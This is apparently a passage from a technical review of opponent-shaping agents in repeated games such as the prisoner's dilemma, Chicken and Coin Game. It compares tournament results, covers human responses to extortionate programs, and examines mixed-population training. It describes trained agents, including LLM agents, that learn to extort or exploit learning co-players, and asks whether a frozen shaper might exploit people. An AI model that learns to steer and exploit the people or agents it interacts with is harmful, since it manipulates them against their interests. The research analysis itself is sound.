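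In Coin Game, the tournament's naive learner used PPO and went over each episode's data 80 times. M-FOS had trained with this learner and beat it 0.41 to −0.45 per step. SHAPER had trained with PPO learners that went over their data only twice, yet it did better, winning 0.53 to −0.75. DUOS had trained with learners that used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, and it also beat the PPO learner. But DUOS's own learning rule had collapsed to plain REINFORCE, so the win is not evidence that its shaping transferred.

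Much of SHAPER's result may come from skill at collecting coins rather than successful transfer between two versions of PPO, since the naive learner has only 16 episodes to learn to collect them. The tournament did not include a skilled naive learner like the one Khan and colleagues used as a control.

### Language models with different starting policies

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, the researchers deliberately chose the co-player's starting policy. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, and each moved by producing a single letter. The naive learner's prompt contained the rules and the outcome of the last round, and PPO updated the model after every 20-round episode. The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of each outcome, which served as its context. The shaper updated only after each meta-episode of five episodes.

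The researchers varied the starting policy by changing the letters that stood for the moves. In the same game, an untrained model told to answer "H" or "K" cooperates at a different rate from one told to answer "I" or "X". They measured all 325 pairs of capital letters and picked three pairs per game, aiming for a 75%, 50% or 25% chance of cooperating, playing heads or swerving. The resulting policies matched these targets only loosely. In the IPD, the three learners' average cooperation over the five possible prompts was 75%, 66% and 33%, and the least cooperative learner still cooperated 75% of the time after one of the prompts.

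The shaper's reward per round was close to the maximum in every case. The maximum is 4 in this version of the IPD, 1 in matching pennies and 3 in Chicken.

| Target for the learner's start | IPD | Matching pennies | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.99, 0.01 | 0.96, −0.96 | 3.00, 1.00 |
| 50% | 3.95, 0.04 | 0.99, −0.99 | 2.99, 1.01 |
| 25% | 3.98, 0.07 | 0.99, −0.99 | 2.95, 1.05 |

The researchers trained new shapers for each cell of the table and scored them against the same learners they had trained with, although the paper presents this as robustness to different opponents. They also changed the shapers' training settings from one learner to another. In the IPD, for example, the PPO clipping range varied from 0.0001 to 0.2. The table is therefore evidence that the training method works from several starting points, but it doesn't show how a shaper trained on the 75% learner would perform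 against the 25% one.

The experiments do show how much a starting policy can matter. In Chicken, two naive learners first played each other, one with extra information about past rounds in the current episode. The better-informed learner averaged 2.60 and its opponent 1.38. When the opponent's moves were labelled with different letters, the better-informed learner got 1.00 in every run and its opponent 3.00. The models' initial policies had determined which one gave way. A shaper trained against the relabelled opponent still earned 2.99, so shaping overcame initial policies that had favoured the opponent.

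The shaper's initial policy can also matter. When the researchers presented the payoffs as a table instead of a sentence, newly trained shapers averaged 3.50 in the IPD, compared with 3.96 with the original prompt. They suspect that the new prompt made the shaper's initial policy worse.

As a further check, the trained pairs played games of 50 and 100 rounds, and their scores hardly changed. Neither player was learning by then, so this shows that their final policies did not depend on game length. The check did not test longer learning runs.

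The learner's near-zero reward in the IPD is surprising, because it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. It may not have learned this during training because it explored too little. When the researchers reversed the order of the moves in the prompt, both models began by cooperating in about 99% of rounds, and some pairs kept cooperating at that rate until the researchers added a bonus for trying both moves. A learner that the shaper has made almost fully cooperative has the same problem, since it rarely defects and so gets little evidence that defecting would earn more. The main experiments included no exploration bonus. Giving the naive learner one would not change its goal or its optimiser, but might be enough to stop the exploitation.

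## Learners of a different kind: other shapers and people

The naive learners tested so far all yielded once yielding raised their own return. Another shaper may refuse to yield, because its co-players always yielded during training. People may also refuse, for reasons such as fairness that don't affect a naive learner. Playing a frozen shaper against either tests whether it has learned something general or only how to handle one compliant opponent.

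### Three frozen shapers on a grid

Khan and colleagues trained SHAPER, M-FOS and the Good Shepherd on naive learners in IPD in the Matrix, then paired them with each other for one meta-episode. The shapers' parameters stayed fixed during these games, though SHAPER and M-FOS could still adapt through their memory. The table gives the row player's reward per episode. The last row and column show scores from games with naive learners, which kept learning during play.

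| | vs SHAPER | vs Good Shepherd | vs M-FOS | vs naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 16.48 | 28.61 | 7.32 | 22.44 |
| Good Shepherd | 20.23 | 0 | 1.91 | 16.16 |
| M-FOS | 5.08 | 1.35 | 16.25 | 15.49 |
| Naive learner | 21.49 | 24.35 | 23.88 | 5.56 |

Khan and colleagues take these results as a sign that SHAPER's design leads to more robust policies, even out of distribution. SHAPER earned more than the other frozen shapers when they faced the same unfamiliar partner. It earned 28.61 against the Good Shepherd, compared with 1.35 for M-FOS, and 7.32 against M-FOS, compared with 1.91 for the Good Shepherd. Pairs that included SHAPER also earned more in total, with 48.84 for SHAPER and the Good Shepherd and 12.40 for SHAPER and M-FOS, compared with 3.26 for the Good Shepherd and M-FOS.

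The claim looks weaker next to what SHAPER could have earned. A naive learner that had time to adapt to M-FOS got 23.88, more than three times SHAPER's 7.32, so SHAPER's generalisation gap in that pairing was probably at least 16 points. M-FOS did even worse in the pairing, scoring 5.08, slightly less than two naive learners each get when they play each other.

SHAPER got its best result, 28.61, against the Good Shepherd, whose policy never changes. SHAPER had no learning to influence and needed only a good response to a fixed policy, so this result is not evidence of shaping. It did find a better response than the naive learner did. The earlier test with a co-player that stops learning was similar, and memory is a plausible reason for SHAPER's success in both.

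Two copies of the Good Shepherd playing each other earned exactly zero in every seed. Players in this game receive rewards only when they interact, and they can interact only after both have picked up a coin, so the copies probably never completed an interaction. A naive learner explores until it finds one by chance, and each copy may have come to depend on a partner that would do this.

M-FOS earned 16.25 with its own copy and very little with the other two shapers. The scores alone don't show whether the low results came from each player trying to exploit the other or from poor coordination over which coins to collect and when to interact. Copies would coordinate more easily because they behave the same way.

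The experiment also doesn't establish that SHAPER's design caused the difference in cross-play. Khan and colleagues suspect that M-FOS's more complicated architecture made it harder for evolution strategies to find good solutions, and M-FOS did earn less than SHAPER against naive learners. M-FOS may therefore have done poorly in cross-play because it was less well trained, in which case an equally well-trained M-FOS might be as robust as SHAPER.

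### Holding out in the prisoner's dilemma

Besides the frozen shapers, the tournament of Lee and colleagues included three hand-designed methods that learn during play: LOLA-OM, POLA-OM and Reciprocator. LOLA-OM is a version of LOLA that fits a model of its opponent's policy to the moves it observes. POLA-OM does the same for POLA, the proximal variant of LOLA, which limits how far behaviour can shift in one update.

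Each column in the table below shows one player's reward per round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) against the co-player named on the left. Each player receives a reward of 1 for mutual defection and 3 for mutual cooperation.

| Co-player | M-FOS | SHAPER | DUOS | Naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA-OM | 1.66 | 1.92 | 2.58 | 2.60 |
| POLA-OM | 1.43 | 1.61 | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| Reciprocator | 2.61 | 2.39 | 2.53 | 1.93 |
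| M-FOS | – | 1.35 | 1.73 | 1.08 |
| M-FOS-H | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| SHAPER | 1.42 | – | 1.93 | 1.57 |
| COALA-PG reconstruction | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.61 | 1.93 |
| DUOS | 2.00 | 2.13 | 2.93 | 0.90 |

M-FOS earned 3.88 against the naive learner, but only 1.66 against LOLA-OM and 1.42 against SHAPER. The naive learner did better than M-FOS against those two opponents. Across the seven opponents they had in common, the naive learner averaged 1.72 and M-FOS 1.63. M-FOS finished fourth of nine and the naive learner eighth, but M-FOS's lead over the naive learner came entirely from their direct meeting.

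The scores show roughly how often both players defected. In each round, the pair scores a total of 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. M-FOS and SHAPER averaged a combined 2.77 per round, so they must have both defected in roughly 74% to 80% of rounds. M-FOS and M-FOS-H averaged a combined 2.09, so they must have both defected in at least 97%.

M-FOS received only an approximation of SHAPER's policy as input, which may have hurt its performance against SHAPER. But it also did badly against LOLA-OM and M-FOS-H, whose memory-one policies it received exactly, so inexact input can't fully explain its poor results.

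A more general explanation is that these shapers had learned to make a co-player cooperate while they defected. This works on a learner that cooperates more when cooperation is rewarded. If each player waits for the other to cooperate more, both get little more than the payoff for mutual defection, just as two extortioners do. LOLA-OM has the same difficulty even though it isn't meta-trained, because its formula assumes that the opponent is a naive learner.

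DUOS had trained against both naive learners and copies of itself. It earned 2.93 with copies of itself and 2.58 with LOLA-OM, both close to full cooperation. It earned only 1.73 with M-FOS and 1.93 with SHAPER, so its ability to cooperate did not carry over fully to shapers that had never trained with a partner like it.

### When two shapers want different things

The reason frozen shapers clash is clearer in the other games. For each game, the next table compares what M-FOS earned against a naive learner with what M-FOS and SHAPER earned against each other.

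| Game | M-FOS against a naive learner | How M-FOS gets this | Result if both players try it | M-FOS, SHAPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3.91 | Goes straight while the learner swerves | They crash and get 0 each | 0.06, 0.26 |
| IPD | 3.88 | Defects while the learner cooperates | They both defect and get 1 each | 1.42, 1.35 |
| Matching pennies | 0.47 | Anticipates the learner's changes | One player's gain is the other's loss | −0.35, 0.35 |
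| Stag Hunt | 3.93 | Hunts stag together with the learner | They both hunt stag and get 4 each | 3.97, 3.97 |

In Chicken, M-FOS and SHAPER crashed in about 94% of rounds. The scores are consistent with M-FOS alone swerving in almost all the other rounds, which would have given SHAPER 4 and M-FOS 1 in each. Either player could have guaranteed itself 1 per round by always swerving. The naive learner, which learned to swerve, earned 0.98 against each of them. Measured against that score, the generalisation gap was at least 0.92 for M-FOS and 0.72 for SHAPER.

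Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER crashed because they had trained only against naive learners. This fits the payoffs, since a shaper whose opponents always swerve in the end is never rewarded for learning when to swerve itself. But agents can learn not to swerve in other ways too. LOLA-OM, which had no meta-training, also crashed into M-FOS in about 90% of rounds. DUOS crashed into both M-FOS and SHAPER, although it got 2.92 with copies of itself and 2.44 with LOLA-OM. It was using a rule learned in the IPD, so it had no practice at Chicken.

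The result is the opposite in Stag Hunt. A shaper earns most from a naive learner by getting it to hunt stag, which is also the best outcome for the learner. When two shapers meet, each therefore steers the other toward the outcome that is best for both. M-FOS earned between 3.77 and 3.97 against SHAPER, LOLA-OM, POLA-OM and the naive learner, and finished first of seven, but it finished last in Chicken. Lee and colleagues used the same method and the same kind of training opponent in both games, so a shaper's success against naive learners is a poor guide to how it will perform against other shapers unless one also considers the game's payoffs.

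Compatible interests make coordination easier in Stag Hunt but don't guarantee it, and some pairings still went badly. M-FOS earned 3.57 against DUOS and 2.91 against Reciprocator. Reciprocator scored poorly against every opponent, including the naive learner, against which it earned only 1.92.

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game. M-FOS won 0.47 per round against the naive learner but lost 0.35 to SHAPER, 0.12 to POLA-OM and 0.06 to DUOS. A player has to depart from random play to exploit a learner, and M-FOS keeps the same policy for a whole episode. SHAPER chooses round by round, so it had up to 20 rounds to detect and exploit any pattern in M-FOS's play.

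That may be why SHAPER's skill transferred better here. It won 0.35 from M-FOS and 0.15 from M-FOS-H, compared with 0.13 from the naive learner. Identifying an opponent's current behavior is useful regardless of how the opponent acquired it, whereas predicting its next update requires knowing how it learns. SHAPER won only 0.01 from POLA-OM and lost narrowly to DUOS, apparently because both offered little to exploit.

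In Coin Game, SHAPER earned 0.03 per step against M-FOS, which lost 0.30, for a combined reward of −0.27. A coin adds 1 to the pair's total if its owner takes it and subtracts 1 if the other player does, so the negative total means the two took more of each other's coins than their own. Both shapers beat DUOS, though perhaps only because they were better at collecting coins.

### Comparing a frozen shaper with a specialist

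These scores don't show what M-FOS would have earned if it had trained against each opponent. Lu and colleagues trained specialists that give a rough estimate for LOLA. M-MAML is a meta-learner that learns only a good starting policy and then takes ordinary gradient steps. M-FOS's score is listed first, and the last two columns use the better of two optimisers.

| M-FOS trained and tested against | IPD, using PPO | IPD, using a genetic algorithm | Matching pennies | Chicken |
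|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.745, −1.69 | 0.20, −0.20 | 0.97, −1.03 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 | 0.19, −0.19 | −0.94, 0.87 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 | 0.22, −0.22 | 0.86, −1.08 |

Against LOLA in the IPD, M-FOS trained with PPO received almost exactly the payoff for mutual cooperation. When trained with the genetic algorithm, M-FOS exploited LOLA, whose payoff was slightly below that for mutual defection.

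The tournament used different payoffs, so the comparison needs a common scale. One that sets mutual defection to 0 and mutual cooperation to 1 is

rescaled score = (score − mutual defection) / (mutual cooperation − mutual defection).

This is x + 2 for the older payoffs and (x − 1)/2 for the newer ones.

| | Lu and colleagues, specialist M-FOS | Lee and colleagues, frozen M-FOS |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS against LOLA | 1.27 (0.97 with PPO) | 0.33 |
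| LOLA against M-FOS | −0.09 (0.98 with PPO) | 0.27 |
| M-FOS against a naive learner | 1.49 | 1.44 |
| Naive learner against LOLA | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Against LOLA, the frozen shaper scored 0.94 less than the best specialist and 0.64 less than the specialist trained with PPO, the optimiser Lee and colleagues also used. Against naive learners, which M-FOS had trained on in both cases, the difference was only 0.05.

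Three things besides the missing training could have affected the LOLA result. The payoffs don't match completely even after rescaling, because a lone defector gets 2 on both scales but a lone cooperator gets −1 with the older payoffs and −0.5 with the newer ones. The earlier LOLA also worked from M-FOS's actual policy, whereas LOLA-OM has to estimate it from observed moves. Finally, the earlier experiments ran for 100 episodes with exact, discounted returns, while the tournament ran for 50 episodes of 20 sampled rounds.

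The small change in the naive-learner scores suggests that payoffs and format were not the main cause. The change in LOLA is harder to rule out, but the last row of the table gives a partial check. LOLA-OM was, if anything, an easier partner for a naive learner, which scored 0.80 with it and 0.48 with the earlier LOLA. Against LOLA, the specialist beat the naive learner's score by 0.79, or by 0.49 with PPO, while the frozen shaper scored 0.47 below the naive learner. M-FOS therefore very probably scored much lower because it had not trained against LOLA, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

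The loss seems to have been much smaller in matching pennies, where both papers use the same payoffs. Frozen M-FOS won 0.16 per round from LOLA-OM, and the specialist won 0.19 from LOLA. But the tournament's LOLA took larger steps, and larger steps had made the naive learner easier to exploit in this game. A specialist trained against the tournament's version might therefore have won well over 0.19.

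In Chicken, the M-FOS specialist learned to yield to LOLA, which a frozen shaper cannot learn to do. LOLA tends to go straight after a single update, whatever its opponent does. Two LOLA agents scored −85.96 each with the older payoffs, which means they crashed in about 86% of rounds. The specialist scored −0.94 against LOLA, close to the −1 it would get by always swerving.

When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS learn its opening policy, the scores switched to 0.5 for M-FOS and −1.5 for LOLA. These scores correspond to M-FOS almost always going straight and LOLA swerving in about 99.5% of rounds. M-FOS could now commit before LOLA's first update, and LOLA gave way after a few heavily penalized crashes. Whether it is better to yield or hold out against the same learning rule can therefore depend on who commits first. M-FOS and SHAPER could not determine which was better during the tournament,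 since neither had trained against an opponent that might refuse to swerve.

### How people respond to extortion

People differ from naive learners in both what they want and how they learn. Trained shapers often play strategies close to extortion, so experiments pitting people against hand-designed extortioners give some idea of how people might respond to such a shaper.

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had sixty students each play 60 rounds of the IPD against one of four fixed computer programs, two extortionate and two generous. Both kinds of program made cooperation the student's most profitable choice, but the generous ones let the student earn at least as much as the program. The students did not know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program.

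Both extortioners earned more than the people they played, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs. The strong extortioner averaged €0.192 per round and the strongly generous program €0.237. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortioners and in 67.7% with generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 facing a generous program.

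Against the strong extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about €0.011 per round and cost the program €0.029. A naive learner would cooperate more to avoid this loss, because its gradient ignores the other player's earnings. Hilbe and colleagues think that many of the students wanted a fair result, and more than half reported afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. Alternatively, 60 rounds may have been too few for them to discover that cooperating earned them more.

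*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested both explanations with 256 students. It used the strong extortioner and the strongly generous program from the earlier experiment, and the same payoffs as Lee and colleagues' tournament. Some students played 60 rounds and others 500, and only half knew that their opponent was a computer.

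Extortion earned more than generosity only when students knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds. In that case, the extortioner averaged 2.94 per round and the generous program 2.26. The students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. When students knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs did equally well. When students did not know, the generous program did better, and its lead was larger over 500 rounds than over 60.

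The extortioner's strategy makes its surplus over mutual defection three times the other player's, so it would earn 3.73 against a learner that always cooperated. Even in its best case, it earned only 2.94, which implies an average of about 1.65 for the students.

A frozen shaper trained on naive learners might therefore be poorly suited to people. Its policy could depend on them giving in sooner than they do, and if a person refused to cooperate in order to punish it, it could respond as if that person were just learning slowly. However, the programs in these experiments played fixed strategies, and no participant faced a shaper that first encourages cooperation and then exploits it. People might respond quite differently to that.

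### The Good Shepherd with human participants

After training the Good Shepherd on artificial learners, its designers tested it with human participants. The mechanism also steered people's behaviour towards the outcomes the designers wanted.

Playing against people is a larger change of learner than any in the tournament, since people don't take gradient steps or start from random policies. But the theory of commitment suggests that a fixed policy can work on anyone who eventually notices which actions earn more reward.

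The resource-sharing game also made the test easier, because participants have less reason to resist a mechanism that aims at their own welfare. Hilbe and colleagues' generous programs had the same advantage, because a person who maximised earnings against them also got an equal outcome. The result with people is good evidence that a mechanism trained on simulated learners can guide human behaviour when both sides benefit. It is not evidence about whether the mechanism could exploit people, which "The Good Shepherd" did not test.

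One alternative is to train on human data from the start, as *HCMD-zero* (2022) does for the Public Investment Game, in which a mechanism redistributes the proceeds of a group's contributions. HCMD-zero learns by competing against copies of itself for participants' votes (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022, *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*).

After seven rounds of training, HCMD-zero was compared with a redistribution rule called Liberal Egalitarian in a new set of human games. It received 54.3% of the votes, with a p-value just under 0.06. Participants contributed about as much under either mechanism, and the balance between productivity and equality was similar. Gemp and colleagues describe HCMD-zero as consistently preferred to the alternatives, which is a strong claim for such a narrow lead. The comparison also doesn't show how much the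 human data helped, because it didn't include a mechanism trained on simulated learners as the alternative.

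## Training on a mixed population

A shaper that has played only naive learners has had no training in giving way, which may be why M-FOS and SHAPER crashed into each other in Chicken. Several groups have therefore trained shapers on mixtures of co-players. Outer training still raises the average return over the population ρ, but which behaviour earns a high average return depends on the co-players in ρ.

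### How the share of naive learners changes the best policy

Suppose a shaper has to choose one fixed policy for the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) with the older payoffs, either tit-for-tat or the extortion policy with χ = 3 described earlier. A share s of its co-players are naive learners, which end up cooperating with any policy that makes cooperation profitable. The rest play tit-for-tat.

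Tit-for-tat earns −1 per round from both kinds of co-player. Extortion earns −0.71 from a naive learner that has learned to cooperate, but it does badly against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat copies each of the extortioner's defections, and the extortioner always answers defection with defection, so cooperation usually dies out within about 20 rounds and both players then get −2. Over the whole population, extortion averages

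−0.71s − 2(1 − s) = −2 + 1.29s,

which is better than −1 only if s is above 78%. A shaper that gains more from naive learners needs fewer of them. With M-FOS's score of −0.51, the threshold is 67%.

| Share of naive learners | Tit-for-tat | Extortion | Extorting only the naive learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.36 | −0.86 |
| 78% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.78 |
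| 90% | −1.00 | −0.84 | −0.74 |
| 100% | −1.00 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

The last column is for a shaper that can tell its co-players apart. Its advantage over the better fixed policy is 0.29s below the threshold and 1 − s above it, so it peaks at 0.22 when the share is 78%. In a population with only one kind of co-player, the advantage is zero, so training does not reward learning the distinction. These figures ignore the reward lost while the shaper identifies its co-player, which could be large if the co-player responds to an exploratory defection by defecting from then on.

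If the other co-players are copies of the shaper, the scores for tit-for-tat and extortion stay the same, since two extortioners also get −2 each. But the copies change during training, so the result depends on what each agent treats as fixed. If both copies always change together, each gains one point when they switch from extortion to tit-for-tat. If each agent treats the other as fixed, an agent that faces an extortioner gets −2 by extorting back and −1.57 by always cooperating, so it gains by cooperating more. An agent that faces a constant defector can do no better than defect, so two constant defectors never change.

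Copies can also settle on a convention that other players don't follow. Suppose two copies open with a defection and then a cooperation, and keep cooperating only if the other player did the same. They lose almost nothing in a long game with each other. But a tit-for-tat player, which opens with cooperation, would break the convention in the first round, and the copy would defect from then on. Training on copies alone would never penalise this failure.

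### M-FOS moves from naive learners to self-play

To prepare M-FOS agents for play against each other, Lu and colleagues trained each agent against a naive learner with probability λ and against another M-FOS agent otherwise, lowering λ from 1 to 0 over the course of training. When two shapers learn independently from scratch, the outcome depends heavily on where they start, and many games have several stable outcomes, some of them poor. Training on naive learners first gives both agents a similar starting point. The idea comes from the tracing procedure in game theory, in which players begin with a shared guess about how the others will behave and then repeatedly adjust to one another.

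The paper describes the schedule only in general terms, but Lee and colleagues found the numbers in its code. In the IPD, λ falls by 0.0015 per update and reaches 0 at update 667 of 1,024. In Coin Game, it falls by 0.005 per update and reaches 0 at update 200 of 1,000. When Lee and colleagues ran the schedule, naive learners took up about a third of the updates in the IPD and a tenth in Coin Game.

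M-FOS agents trained this way averaged −1.01 per round with each other in the IPD and −0.01 in Chicken, almost exactly the payoffs for full cooperation. In the IPD, most of the policies they played in the final episode were close to tit-for-tat. In Coin Game, they averaged 0.086 per step, compared with 0.018 for two PPO learners.

All of these scores come from agents playing co-players they had trained with. Tit-for-tat cooperates with any player that reciprocates, whether or not they trained together. But M-FOS takes its co-player's policy as input and chooses a new policy before every episode, so its behaviour with a familiar partner does not show what it would choose with an unfamiliar one. Lu and colleagues do not report how the self-play agents fared against naive learners. In the IPD, the last 357 updates included no naive learners, so that stage did not reward the agents for retaining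 the ability to exploit them.

The schedule worked less reliably in Coin Game than in the IPD. When Lee and colleagues reran it in the IPD, the agents averaged 2.99 per round, where full cooperation earns 3. In Coin Game, only one of three runs with the original code reached their pass mark of three-quarters of the published score. In their own version of the game, two runs did well and the third ended slightly below zero. The Coin Game schedule removes naive learners much earlier, which might leave the agents without a good common starting point, but no experiment has tested this.

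### COALA-PG keeps both kinds of co-player throughout

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (ICLR 2025) introduced COALA-PG and explained why a mixture might produce cooperation. COALA-PG corrects an error in how shapers learn from sampled play. A naive learner usually updates on a batch of B games played in parallel, so one action by the shaper has only about 1/B as much influence on that update as it would in a batch of one. But the action's immediate effect on the shaper's reward in that game does not shrink as B grows.

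Meulemans and colleagues derived a policy gradient that balances the two effects:

∇J = E[Σ ∇ log π(a | h) × (G_now/B + G_later)].

The sum runs over every action a in all B games. The history h contains everything the shaper has seen in that game since the meta-episode began, and ∇ log π(a | h) is the change in parameters that makes the action more likely. G_now is the reward still to come in the same game before the episode ends. G_later is the reward from all later episodes, averaged over the B games. The estimator is unbiased, and it does not require derivatives of the co-player's update or access to the co-player's policy.

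Suppose that B is 16, and that by cooperating at a certain step in all 16 games, the shaper would lose 1 point per game now and gain 3 points per game later, because the co-player would learn to cooperate. Cooperating at that step in just one game then loses 1 point in that game and raises later rewards by 3/16 of a point per game. COALA-PG divides G_now by B, so it weighs a loss of 1/16 against a gain of 3/16 and reinforces cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues used the M-FOS code to reconstruct the rule it used in Coin Game, and found that the rule does not divide G_now by B. It therefore weighs a loss of 1 against a gain of 3/16 and reinforces defection. The problem does not affect M-FOS in matrix games, where Lu and colleagues used exact returns.

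#### Why naive learners might be necessary

Before testing the estimator, Meulemans and colleagues studied the mixture itself in the IPD, using memory-one policies and exact gradients. Their payoffs are the older ones plus 2, so mutual defection earns 0 and mutual cooperation earns 1. Shapers trained only on naive learners learned to extort them, even if they started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they became cooperative. As in the example above, each could gain by cooperating more with an extortioner that it treated as fixed. The researchers think this is also why M-FOS's schedule works.

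Shapers that trained only with other shapers ended up in mutual defection. Each shaper updates its parameters only after a meta-episode, so it never observes how its behaviour affects what another shaper learns. In a mixed population, the naive learners provide this information. For a pair of constant defectors, the gradient was zero except when the shaper had defected and its co-player had cooperated. In that case, the gradient favoured cooperating next, because this teaches naive learners that cooperation is rewarded. Agents that started close to constant defection first learned to shape the naive learners and later to cooperate with each other.

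Agents that started at tit-for-tat also moved away from it, because a slightly different policy shaped naive learners faster. These agents still cooperated fully with each other.

The same analysis explains why LOLA agents cooperate when they look one or a few learning steps ahead but do badly together when they look 20 steps ahead. Each agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the other agent's current policy. After a few steps, the simulated learner still resembles the other agent, but after 20 it has become an ordinary naive learner that gives in to extortion. The researchers froze a 20-step agent's policy and paired it with a new naive learner, which it extorted. The low scores between LOLA agents therefore came from mutual extortion, not from a failure to learn shaping. When the researchers mixed in the ordinary gradient, which treats the other agent as fixed, the 20-step agents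 did better together.

#### The pools and the results

For the main IPD experiments, Meulemans and colleagues trained recurrent networks on meta-episodes of 20 episodes, each 10 rounds long, with 16 games in parallel. In the pure pool, a single shaper met only naive learners. The mixed pool had four shapers. Each met a naive learner 75% of the time and otherwise met one of the other three shapers, without being told which type of co-player it faced. The 75% share is close to the 78% at which telling co-players apart helps most in the simplified example. They also tried a pool with no naive learners, but did not test these agents with any other mix, so the results do not show how much the exact share matters.

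In the pure pool, the shaper got naive learners to cooperate early in the meta-episode and exploited them towards the end. In the mixed pool, the shapers extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, but they defected when the pool had no naive learners. Agents with the same network also defected in the mixed pool if they used M-FOS's rule or a gradient that ignored the parallel games. Training in a mixed pool is therefore not enough if the learning algorithm cannot detect the delayed benefit of shaping.

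COALA-PG also worked in CleanUp-lite, a grid game in which two players harvest apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Either player can "zap" the other, freezing it for five steps. COALA-PG agents from a mixed pool earned a higher combined reward than agents trained with the other methods, shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped less. Naive learners starting from scratch would have learned too slowly in this game, so each one in the mixed pool started as a copy of a current shaper. The naive learners' starting policies therefore changed throughout training.

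The naive learners in the IPD varied less. All used the same algorithm and step size, and each started from one of ten sets of network weights. These sets differed only in their hidden weights. The output layer started at zero in all ten, so every learner began by cooperating exactly half the time in every situation.

No trained agent was scored against a co-player from outside the pool. In the closest experiment, COALA-PG agents trained alongside agents that used M-FOS's rule and, as before, naive learners. The COALA-PG and M-FOS agents both earned about 0.85 per round, although M-FOS agents had ended up defecting when they trained only with each other and naive learners. COALA-PG agents can therefore draw a different kind of shaper into cooperation if the two train together. A frozen COALA-PG agent that met M-FOS for the first time might do much worse.

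#### The attempted reproduction

Lee and colleagues rebuilt COALA-PG without any released code and reproduced only the pure-pool result. On the pure pool, their version had returns of 1.38 and 1.40, well above the pass mark of 0.40. On the mixed pool, its recovery was 0.035, far below the pass mark of 0.5. They tried again with the number of optimiser steps given in the paper, and that also failed.

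The first result suggests that the reconstructed estimator works, so the problem is probably specific to the mixed pool. The reconstruction could have a mistake in how it samples shapers or combines their gradients, or cooperation in the mixed pool could depend on details that the paper does not give. The failure makes the mixed-pool result for recurrent agents less certain, but it does not cast doubt on the analysis with exact gradients, which Lee and colleagues did not try to reproduce. The pure-pool version that entered the tournament earned only 1.13 to 1.62 per round against the other meta-learned shapers, but it had no chance to learn cooperation from a mixed pool.

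### Co-players that do not learn

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on COALA-PG, removed naive learners from the population. Their agents are recurrent networks that play single 100-round games of the IPD. Each agent plays half of its games against another agent in training and half against a fixed memory-one player whose five probabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent isn't told what it is facing and has to infer it from the moves.

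No co-player in this design has a learning rule that operates between episodes. Co-players adapt within the game, as each network's internal state responds to the other player's moves. In the terms used earlier, they have history but no context.

Weis and colleagues trained agents in two ways. One was A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard policy-gradient method. The other was their own algorithm, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which trains a network to predict the moves and rewards in a game. The agent then uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and shifts probability towards actions with higher predicted returns:

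π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) × exp(βQ(h, a)).

Here p is the network's prediction of the agent's own next action, Q is the average return in the simulations, and β is a constant that sets the size of the shift. After each batch of games, the researchers retrained the network on all the games so far, including those played with the shifted policy, so the improvement accumulated.

With both algorithms, trained agents cooperated with each other. When the fixed players were removed, the agents ended up in mutual defection. The same happened when the population stayed the same but each agent was told what it was facing, including the exact probabilities of a fixed player.

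The second version shows that variety alone does not produce cooperation. An agent that is told it is facing another trained agent can learn a separate policy for those games, and that policy can decline into defection just as it does when the population contains only trained agents. Without labels, an agent has to start every game the same way and adapt as it plays, so what it learns from fixed players also affects how it treats other agents. The test without fixed players is less clear for PPI, because the 200,000 games used to pretrain its network also excluded them. A2C had no such pretraining and gave the same result.

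#### From best response to cooperation

Weis and colleagues propose that agents first learn to find a best response within the game, which makes them vulnerable to extortion, and that their attempts to extort each other then lead them to cooperate. They tested each step separately.

First, the researchers trained an agent only against random fixed players. It learned to identify a player's strategy during the game and move towards the best response. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because the frozen agent cooperated more whenever that seemed to increase its reward. With PPI, the extortioner scored about 0.9 per round, more than its opponent but less than the 1 it would have scored under full cooperation. With A2C, it scored about 1.25, although its irregular play suggested that it had found a peculiar weakness in its opponent.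 Finally, the researchers paired two of these extortioners and let both keep training. Each got the other to cooperate more within a game, and training then reinforced the change.

The last part was less stable with A2C. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into defection, depending on the random seed. Since the training setup followed COALA-PG's, this instability may be relevant to the failed reproduction, though the two populations are quite different.

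These experiments show that each step of the path can happen, but a simpler process might also contribute to cooperation in the full mixture. Some of the random fixed players behave roughly like tit-for-tat, and an agent that learns to cooperate with them might treat other agents the same way because it cannot tell them apart. Both altered set-ups would also prevent this. But such players are a minority. Some fixed players respond to the other player's last move, cooperating with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. In a long game, cooperating with these players earns a higher score than defecting only if p − q is greater than about one half, which holds for one in eight of them. Early in training, the agents mostly defected against fixed players that did not resemble tit-for-tat.

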